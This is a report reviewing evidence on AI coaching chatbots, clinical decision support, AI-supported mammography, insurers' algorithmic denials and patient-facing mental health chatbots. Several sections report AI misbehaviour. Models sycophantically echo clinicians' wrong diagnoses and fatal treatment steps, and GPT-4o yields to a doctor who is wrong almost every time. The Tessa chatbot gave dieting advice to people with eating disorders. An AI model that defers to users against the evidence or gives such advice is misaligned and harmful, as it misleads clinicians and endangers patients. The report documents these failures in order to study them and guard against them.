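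| Group | Participants analysed | Progress (1 to 7) | How specific the goals were (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 105 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| Written questions | 111 | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| AI coach | 107 | 3.45 | 2.04 |

The AI coach, Leon, did better than no support by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. It didn't do significantly better than the written questions, although a trial of this size could miss a small difference. People did, however, feel more accountable for their goals after talking to Leon than after answering the written questions, and those who felt more accountable tended to report more progress.

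The analysis leaves out 194 of the 517 participants (38%): 89 failed the attention checks in the first session, and 105 didn't return for the second. Reassuringly, the losses between sessions were similar in all three groups, but that comparison doesn't cover the 89 who failed the checks. The people who stayed may also have been more diligent than ordinary employees.

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared Trucey, an AI coach based on negotiation theory, with ChatGPT and a traditional handbook in a study of 267 people, with 15 follow-up interviews. Trucey significantly reduced people's fear of negotiating. But the handbook scored higher than both AIs on usability and on how empowered people felt, partly because they could look back over all of it. In interviews, people liked being able to rehearse with the AI at any time but found its guidance wordy and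 fragmented. These results describe how people felt about negotiating, and employees who feel less afraid may still not get a raise.

### Reaching a goal and choosing one

Coaches also try to help clients work out whether a goal is worth having. An employee who sets out to become a manager and gets the promotion has succeeded by the usual measure, even if she took on the goal to please her father and hates the job.

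Schimpf and colleagues measured something close to this, self-concordance, which is the degree to which people pursue a goal because they value it rather than because they feel they should. The AI coach made goals much more specific, but self-concordance hardly differed between the three groups. All participants had chosen their own goals, which may have left little room for improvement, and two weeks is a short time for a change of direction. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a randomised experiment with 543 people, also focused on how specific and difficult the goals were and how committed people felt to them.

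The trials therefore support using AI to turn a vague intention into a plan. They provide little evidence on whether AI helps with self-knowledge, judgement or relationships with colleagues, which are common reasons for hiring a coach.

### The case that AI coaching isn't coaching

Tatiana Bachkirova, a professor of coaching psychology, accepts chatbots that give stress-relief tips or help a client prepare for a session. In Oxford Brookes University's *Why AI can't replace the human touch in coaching*, she objects to calling them coaches. She argues that software cannot form a genuine relationship, make moral judgements or adapt to an unpredictable conversation, and that AI coaching falls short of even very basic human coaching. In *'AI coaching'* (2024), she and Rob Kemp asked whether the technology makes coaching more democratic or offers an "ersatz". She also warns that AI coaching tends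 to serve only the organisation's goals.

The usual defense of AI coaching is that it widens access. Schimpf and colleagues point out that coaching goes mostly to managers and executives because it is expensive, while an additional chatbot conversation costs almost nothing. For a warehouse worker, an AI coach usually doesn't replace a human one.

This reply is partly right, but if the alternative to a chatbot is no coach, it could also be a worksheet or a handbook, which costs even less. In the two recent studies, the written material did about as well as the chatbot on progress and better on usability. A worksheet also leaves no transcript on a server. The chatbot's advantages are that it can rehearse a conversation with people, press them for detail and make them feel accountable, so an employer should buy one for those purposes.

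Bachkirova's warning about whose goals the AI serves is easier to test than her claim about genuine relationships. Of the 107 people who talked to the AI coach Leon, 70 set at least one goal outside their career, so an AI coach doesn't have to limit people to their employer's goals. But no employer paid for Leon or wrote its instructions. Before a company launches a coaching chatbot, someone should test it by posing as an employee who wants to work fewer hours or leave for a competitor. If the chatbot steers the conversation back to work targets, it is putting the employer's goals ahead of the employee's.

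### Who sees what when the employer pays

An employer that pays for coaching has some right to know whether people use it and find it helpful. It also has an interest in learning who is unhappy, ill or about to resign. ICF's commentary therefore recommends that contracts specify who can see reports. Many human coaches write any report with the client and let her decide whether to share it. A chatbot can likewise draft a summary that the client can edit, send or delete.

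A reasonable division of access would be:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The employee | All her own conversations, which she can export and delete |
| Her human coach | The conversations she chooses to share |
| Her manager | Nothing, unless she sends it |
| HR | How many people use the service and, for large groups, broad topics |
| The vendor's staff | Single conversations when they investigate a fault or a safety problem, with a log of each access |

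The vendor should enforce these limits in the software, because a new head of HR could drop any that exist only in a policy.

Even then, the employer shouldn't promise complete confidentiality, and employees need to know the limits before they type anything. ICF's commentary warns that other people may be able to read what is on company computers and phones. Coaches also have no legal privilege, so a court can order them to disclose what a client told them, and an employer should assume that a court could order it to hand over transcripts too. The commentary recommends agreeing beforehand on the other exceptions, such as imminent danger to someone.

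Confidentiality makes the chatbot harder to oversee, because reading transcripts is the obvious way to find bad advice. The employer can instead have staff or actors hold invented conversations with the chatbot and have a qualified coach assess the replies. It can also invite employees to send conversations that went badly to a reviewer outside the company.

Employers should never use coaching data in appraisal or dismissal decisions. An employee who tells the chatbot that she dreads presentations is using it as the company asked. If her appraisal mentions this fear, she looks worse than a colleague who has the same fear but never told the chatbot. Once other employees find out, they will stop telling the chatbot about their weaknesses, and it will become useless for both coaching and evaluation. Under ICF's commentary, coaches should not contribute to workplace misconduct investigations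 while they are coaching the employees, and the same separation makes sense for software. Using the data to evaluate performance would probably also make the chatbot a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

### How an "anonymous" summary exposes a team of four

Suppose Lena, Omar, Priya and Tom all use the company's coaching chatbot. Every month, the vendor sends their manager, Sara, a summary without names. In October she reads that:

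- the average stress score was 5.5 out of 10
- one person was struggling after sick leave
- three people were afraid to raise problems with their manager.

Sara knows that only Lena has been on sick leave. She also remembers that Tom complained to her about the rota last week, so she concludes that the other three are afraid of her. She may be wrong about Tom and blame someone who said nothing.

In November, Omar moves to another department, and the remaining three people's stress scores average 4, for a total of 12. October's four scores averaged 5.5, for a total of 22. If the other three scores haven't changed, Omar's was 10, the worst possible. Sara can now tell his new manager that he doesn't cope well with pressure.

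Removing the names didn't protect anyone because Sara already knew so much about the team. A minimum group size makes such guesses harder, but ICF's framework doesn't set one. Staff surveys often hide results for groups smaller than five. Coaching conversations are more intimate than surveys, so ten active users is a more cautious minimum, and a report should leave out any topic that fewer than five of them raised. These numbers are judgements. A very small company should get no topic reports.

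Group size alone isn't enough, however. If HR gets one report on a department of 14 and another on ten of its members, it can subtract one from the other and work out the results for the remaining four. The calculation that exposed Omar also works for a group of ten, though less reliably, because more people's scores may have changed. Reports should therefore cover fixed groups that don't overlap, appear only a few times a year, and contain rounded counts instead of averages or quotations. If everyone in a group says they distrust their manager, she learns what each of them thinks, however large the group is. Such a finding should go to someone above her, if anyone.

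### Before launch

The employer needs a short scope statement that people see before their first conversation. It could read: "This is an AI. It can help you plan, practise and reflect on your work. It can't give medical, legal or psychological help, and it doesn't report to your manager." The employer must make sure that the claim about not reporting to managers is true. ICF's companion list of questions for buyers also covers how the coaching fits the organisation's safeguarding policy.

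The referral list should name services available where the employee lives, with their opening hours and costs. It would usually include a doctor or occupational health service, a counsellor, a union or legal advice service, and a way to report misconduct that bypasses her manager. Somebody should call every number on the list before launch and again every few months.

A human coach should be on call for people who ask for one or whose problem the chatbot can't handle. If 500 employees each have two conversations a month and 2% of these go to the coach, she will have 20 cases a month. At 45 minutes each, they will take 15 hours. Outside her working hours, the chatbot should tell people when she will reply.

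The chatbot also needs rules for what employees may disclose:

| What the employee says | What the chatbot should do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague is harassing her | Explain that telling the chatbot isn't a formal report, and list the ways to make one, inside and outside the company | Decide whether it was harassment, question her for evidence or inform her manager |
| She is ill | Suggest a doctor, and explain how to ask for leave or changes to her work | Diagnose her, predict when she can return or tell HR |
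| She may harm herself or is in danger | Stop coaching and connect her with emergency or crisis help | Continue with her goals for the quarter |

Harassment needs the most thought. An employee who tells the company's chatbot about harassment may believe she has reported it to the company, and then wait weeks for an investigation that nobody has begun. In some places an employer that knows about harassment has a duty to act, so a lawyer should advise on whether a message to the chatbot could count as knowledge. If the employee wants to report, the chatbot can help her write down what happened and show her where to send it, but she should send it herself.

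Before opening the service to everyone, the employer should have testers act out each of these cases in the languages its staff speak, sometimes hinting at the problem instead of stating it plainly. A tester who says "I'd rather not be alone in the office with him" should get the same response as one who uses the word "harassment".

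## AI that advises clinicians and insurers

In much of medicine, a professional sees the AI's output before it affects a patient, whereas a coaching chatbot's reply goes straight to the employee. The professional is responsible for the result, so she needs to know what to check and what to check it against.

| Use | What she must verify | What she signs for | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
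| Diagnosis and treatment advice | That the AI had the right facts, and that its advice fits this patient | The diagnosis, prescription or referral | Missing steps are hard to notice, and the AI may repeat her own mistake |
| Image reading | The whole image, including areas the AI didn't mark | The finding, or the decision to recall the patient | Disease is rare, and marks draw her eye away from the rest |
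| Draft notes | Each statement, against what happened in the consultation | The medical record | Often she has only her memory to compare it with |
| Draft messages | The facts, against the patient's record, and how urgent the problem is | The advice in the reply | The draft reads well, and dozens more are waiting |
| Insurers' coverage decisions | The patient's condition, against the plan's criteria | The denial | She has never met the patient and may have a target to meet |

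An explanation from the AI doesn't replace these checks. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

The largest tests of language models in everyday care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the medical record. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks what she has written and returns a green, yellow or red signal. She must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

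Two large studies of this tool are easy to confuse because they took place in the same network and used almost the same software, but their results differ.

| | Quality improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers, 16 clinics |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
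| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, who work mainly at Penda and at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

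The second is a pragmatic cluster-randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It was pragmatic in that officers worked as usual, with no pressure to follow the AI, and cluster-randomised in that the researchers randomised officers rather than individual patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failure included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

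Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult helped patients recover. It also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%.

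Officers with AI wrote better notes. The odds that expert reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the results for treatment plans were similar. This is weaker evidence of better care than it seems, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The 2025 study has the same weakness because its raters also judged the records. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review by Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), also describes the effects of such tools on patients as uncertain.

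The trial's red alerts suggest that good advice may not reach patients because officers can decide not to act on it, even when a pop-up makes them look at it. Physicians reviewed the advice in 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of it safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At most 42 of those could have involved unsafe advice, so the officers' main mistake was probably leaving out good advice, as the American physicians did with GPT-5.4.

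For more complex treatment decisions, much of the evidence still comes from written cases. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans and scored how fully each plan met requirements that specialists had set. The average score was 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a tool that searched a medical knowledge base, and 66 with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. The gain with the search tool alone was about three-fifths of the gain with the AI system. A hospital testing an AI adviser should compare it with a good reference tool, which may be cheaper and easier to check.

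### Mammography with fewer second readings

Good evidence supports reducing human review in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that only one radiologist needs to read.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI group worked:

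1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without these marks first and then with them.
4. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

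In an early safety analysis of 80,000 women, using AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group had to have more than three cancers detected per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, so detecting more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers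 than without AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met that standard.

Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is based on 82 interval cancers with AI compared with 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's firm result is that radiologists did far less reading without a meaningful loss of safety.

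MASAI justifies less human review because it measured women's outcomes after second readings were reduced. Few proposals to drop a reviewer have such evidence. The trial also kept one radiologist on every examination and used a second where the risk was highest. The result may not carry over to a clinic with less experienced readers, since one hospital unit read all the images, which came from one make of machine and were analysed with one version of the software.

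Other programmes have had encouraging results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, when AI supported the readers in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and the readers' workload fell by a third. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so the women or the radiologists may have differed in other ways.

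The next step would be to remove the remaining radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. This is a good reason to run a larger trial without human readers, but a hospital shouldn't stop using them based on MASAI, which never tested AI alone. According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), MASAI's lead author said that at least one radiologist must still read each screen.

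### When the second opinion echoes the first

A second opinion is useful because it may differ from the first. If a doctor tells the AI what she thinks before asking for its view, it may simply agree with her.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and tested whether AI helped more before or after they formed their own analysis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

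The researchers then compared the diagnoses in 58 of the cases. When the AI went second, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers added this small analysis after the trial, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more systematically, with simulated doctors, in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model saw the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of a doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis.

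Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for the most resistant configuration of Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading input also included harmful next steps, some of which could have killed the patient. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. In another test, a simulated doctor argued with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o gave in every time the doctor was right and 97% of the time when the doctor was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right.

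In Penda's trial, AI Consult used GPT-4o and read the clinical officer's diagnosis before commenting on it. If the model tended to echo that diagnosis, its feedback could have been less useful, but the trial didn't test this. The tool's prompt included instructions to look for problems, which may have reduced the risk somewhat.

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, while an AI that sees the doctor's answer first may echo it. The software can avoid both problems by sending the AI only the facts of the case and keeping its answer hidden until the doctor has recorded her own. She can then compare two separate opinions. The facts are still not completely neutral, because the doctor chose which questions to ask and which symptoms to write down.

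Lopez and colleagues found two measures that help when the AI has to see the doctor's reasoning. The first is to add a statement that the doctor isn't confident in her reasoning, which restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested. The second is to run the case 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% on average and kept 73% of the helpful ones. Neither measure is fully reliable. With GPT-5, one of the prompts they tried increased the repetition of potentially fatal steps.

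### Drafts of notes and messages

An AI-drafted note is riskier than it seems because the next doctor will treat it as fact. If the AI changes "no known allergies" to a penicillin allergy, the error can affect the patient's treatment for years.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that AI improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues cite a Japanese pilot trial in which the notes clinicians produced with AI were better than those they wrote without it, and equally accurate. Accuracy may depend as much on the clinician's editing as on the model.

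Invented negative findings need particular attention because they look routine. In one Kenyan case, the AI stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the officer had recorded nothing about it. A doctor reading such a note later may not remember whether she checked. She should sign the note soon after the visit, with the recording or transcript available if the system keeps one, and check medicines, doses, allergies and negative findings first.

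Doctors can also miss errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated messages with AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the doctors sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited. A clinic can run a similar test in a test inbox before it relies on its doctors to catch errors. It should also have staff sort messages by urgency before anyone looks at the drafts, because even a well-written reply is the wrong response to a patient with chest pain.

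### What the FDA leaves to the clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. Under guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, software falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines
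- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets her independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The 2026 revision is more permissive than the 2022 version, under which the FDA generally expected exempt software to offer several options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

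Tools that flag bleeding on head scans and AI for mammograms remain medical devices. A US version of AI Consult could be exempt if it showed clinicians the basis for its advice. Software for urgent decisions generally stays regulated, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review its reasoning.

The fourth condition makes the doctor's review part of the reason for not regulating the software. The evidence for relying on that review is weak. In the dermatology experiment, citations that seemed to support wrong advice made physicians more likely to accept it. The FDA asks whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but a hospital also needs to know whether its doctors do review it and whether that helps them catch errors. A regulator may not have checked an exempt tool's accuracy. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

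### Testing a tool on local patients

Local validation means measuring a tool's performance on an organisation's own patients before anyone relies on it. The best-known warning about skipping this step is the sepsis model from Epic, a medical record software company. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Such models are often judged by the probability that they score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

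At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A warning would have been most useful for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the patients the model flagged in that group made up just 7% of sepsis cases. Epic later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data.

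A silent run, like the one in CHAI's lifecycle, can reveal such problems before the tool affects patients. The hospital should:

1. Decide in advance how many missed cases and false alarms it will accept.
2. Hide the tool's output from the staff treating the patients.
3. Have clinicians who haven't seen the output establish the correct answer.
4. Count the missed cases and false alarms, for each clinic and patient group.
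5. Check whether the tool gave its warning before staff had already noticed the problem.

The run has to last long enough to include plenty of sick patients. At Michigan, 7% of stays involved sepsis, so 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. If the tool caught a third of them, its true detection rate would probably lie between 22% and 44%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a tool whose vendor says it catches 80%.

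Penda's experience shows why the choice of reviewers matters. Its own quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and rated none of the advice unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician panel later reviewed 1,469 cases and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the first 100 cases would have been well below 1%, so the two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of output. A hospital should therefore include outside reviewers and agree with them on what counts as harmful before the review starts.

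Some of the AI's errors in Kenya would have been hard to predict elsewhere. It read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Staff didn't reliably filter out bad advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared at least partly in the final notes, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

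A silent run can't show how staff will respond, so the hospital also needs a small live pilot. Penda first considered checking each visit as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that clinicians had already explained the plan by then and felt awkward changing it, so it moved the checks earlier. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next, and Penda had to fix this before staff learned to ignore the alerts.

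The pilot should measure care as well as paperwork. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians at two Nigerian clinics examine the same patients as the health workers. The physicians compared the workers' plans from before and after AI feedback, without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. These checks cost more than reviewing notes, but a physician who has seen the patient can notice a symptom that neither the health worker nor the AI recorded.

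### Insurers' denials

An insurer's clinician decides whether a plan will pay for care. She usually works from documents alone, and a denial saves her employer money. An AI's recommendation to deny care therefore needs stricter review than a recommendation to approve it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software to review requests, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do that. The software's recommendations must also take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Colorado's HB 26-1139, from 2026, also reserves denials for qualified clinicians.

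State laws like these often don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older people. Since 2024, federal rules have required a physician or other suitable professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Under Medicare's guidance, a plan also can't end payment based only on a prediction of how long a patient will need care.

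That guidance closely fits the dispute over nH Predict, NaviHealth's algorithm for nursing-home stays. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the algorithm's predictions in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether they did.

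The families also allege that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time, because patients win more than 90% of their appeals, but this doesn't follow. Only about 0.2% of patients appeal, by the families' own account, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody has checked. An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials.

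Requiring clinicians to make denials doesn't guarantee a real review. The Cigna doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim were qualified, and SB 1120 sets no minimum review time. An insurer should have the clinician open the patient's file before seeing the AI's recommendation, then record which criterion the patient fails to meet and the evidence for it. For a nursing-home stay, the evidence might be that the patient can now walk to the bathroom and manage her medicines. A predicted discharge date of day 17 can't show that she is ready to go home, because it describes how long similar patients stayed.

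## Chatbots that talk to patients and people in distress

When no clinician approves a chatbot's replies before patients see them, safety depends on several partial safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits the subjects the chatbot will discuss | People who raise other subjects anyway |
| Tested content | Finds bad replies before launch | Questions nobody tried, and later changes to the software |
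| Risk detection | Flags messages that suggest danger | Hints, private codes and people who keep quiet |
| Handover | Brings in a person | People who don't pick up the phone |
| Later review | Finds bad advice and patterns | Harm that has already happened |

Few services seem to have all five. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of 21 such chatbots. Most had a technical safeguard, such as training on therapy dialogues, but only a few had people overseeing conversations. Just two of the studies formally monitored harm, so we don't know how often the other chatbots harmed people.

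### Scope and testing

Software can keep a chatbot within a narrow scope. When a user mentions suicide, one chatbot in that review bypasses ChatGPT and shows a prewritten message with crisis lines. The message is predictable, but a reply that ends the conversation can leave the user alone at a dangerous moment. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, describes guardrails that harmed people in this way. It seems better for the chatbot to give the crisis number, drop every other subject and keep replying until a person takes over.

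The emergency number a chatbot gives also has to be correct. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a study of 29 chatbots found that most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

Testing the model on its own can greatly overstate how much a chatbot will help patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined being the patient in a written scenario, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

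| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better at naming conditions than the people with AI, and about equally good at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message lacked information the model needed. Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and did hardly better than chance. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was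 told to lie down in a dark room.

The study used models from 2024 and participants who weren't ill, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead patients. Its findings about testing should stay relevant longer. The models' scores on medical exam questions barely predicted how well people did when using them. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were also a poor guide to this, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. A clinic should therefore watch ordinary people use its chatbot before launch. It could also try having the chatbot ask about symptoms one at a time and finish with a single clear recommendation.

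Simulated users are still useful for testing how a chatbot handles suicide risk, because nobody should try an unproven system on people in crisis. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test with ten simulated users who differ in their level of risk and how openly they talk about it. Clinicians rated the conversations, which could last up to 20 turns, long enough for a user to mention suicide only near the end.

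### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after testing

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, announced it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the helpline's staff had recently voted to unionise. NEDA was also promoting Tessa, a chatbot that the company Cass ran for it. NEDA's chief executive first described a move from the helpline to Tessa, but later insisted that these were separate decisions.

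Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). When she asked for more, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which disabled Tessa less than a day later.

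The researchers who built and studied Tessa had given it only prewritten answers. In 2022 Cass added a feature that could generate new ones, so people were no longer using the version that had been studied. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would never have approved it.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity reported that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" foods. That wording soon disappeared, but Cass and the researchers still disagree about who wrote it. Cass says that NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass fixed that too. Fixing single answers works for a chatbot with a fixed script, but when a model writes the answers, each complaint may be one example of a much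 larger fault, so somebody has to test the whole system again.

Rerunning a set of standard questions after every update might well have caught the problem, since Maxwell began with one of the most obvious questions to ask. The testers would have needed to know about eating disorders, because the advice looks harmless to most people. A detector for suicide risk probably wouldn't have helped, because Maxwell had typed nothing alarming and the danger was in the reply.

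After NEDA took Tessa down, it still offered a screening tool and a list of resources. But tens of thousands of people a year had used the helpline, and its staff could have helped the people the chatbot failed. An organisation that replaces a human service should keep that service open until the replacement has worked for some time.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a week, and 50 of them involve a crisis. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of the crises (its sensitivity) and ignores 98% of the other conversations (its specificity).

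- Of the 50 crises, it finds 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,950 other conversations, it flags 2%, or 199.
- Staff therefore receive 244 alerts, of which 45, or about 18%, are real.

As with software that flags misconduct at work, most alerts are false because real cases are rare. Making the detector stricter or more lenient changes the balance:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
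|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 99.5% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 44% |
| 90% and 98% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| 98% and 95% | 49 | 1 | 498 | 9% |

A manager who sees only the alerts will think the strictest setting works best, because she never learns of the ten missed crises. False alarms also do harm by tiring the staff who read them.

Results from real services vary widely depending on who uses the services. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI model that the researchers used to screen conversations flagged all six and five others, so just over half of its flags were correct. Because there were only six cases, the model's true sensitivity (the share of real cases it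 catches) could be as low as 54%.

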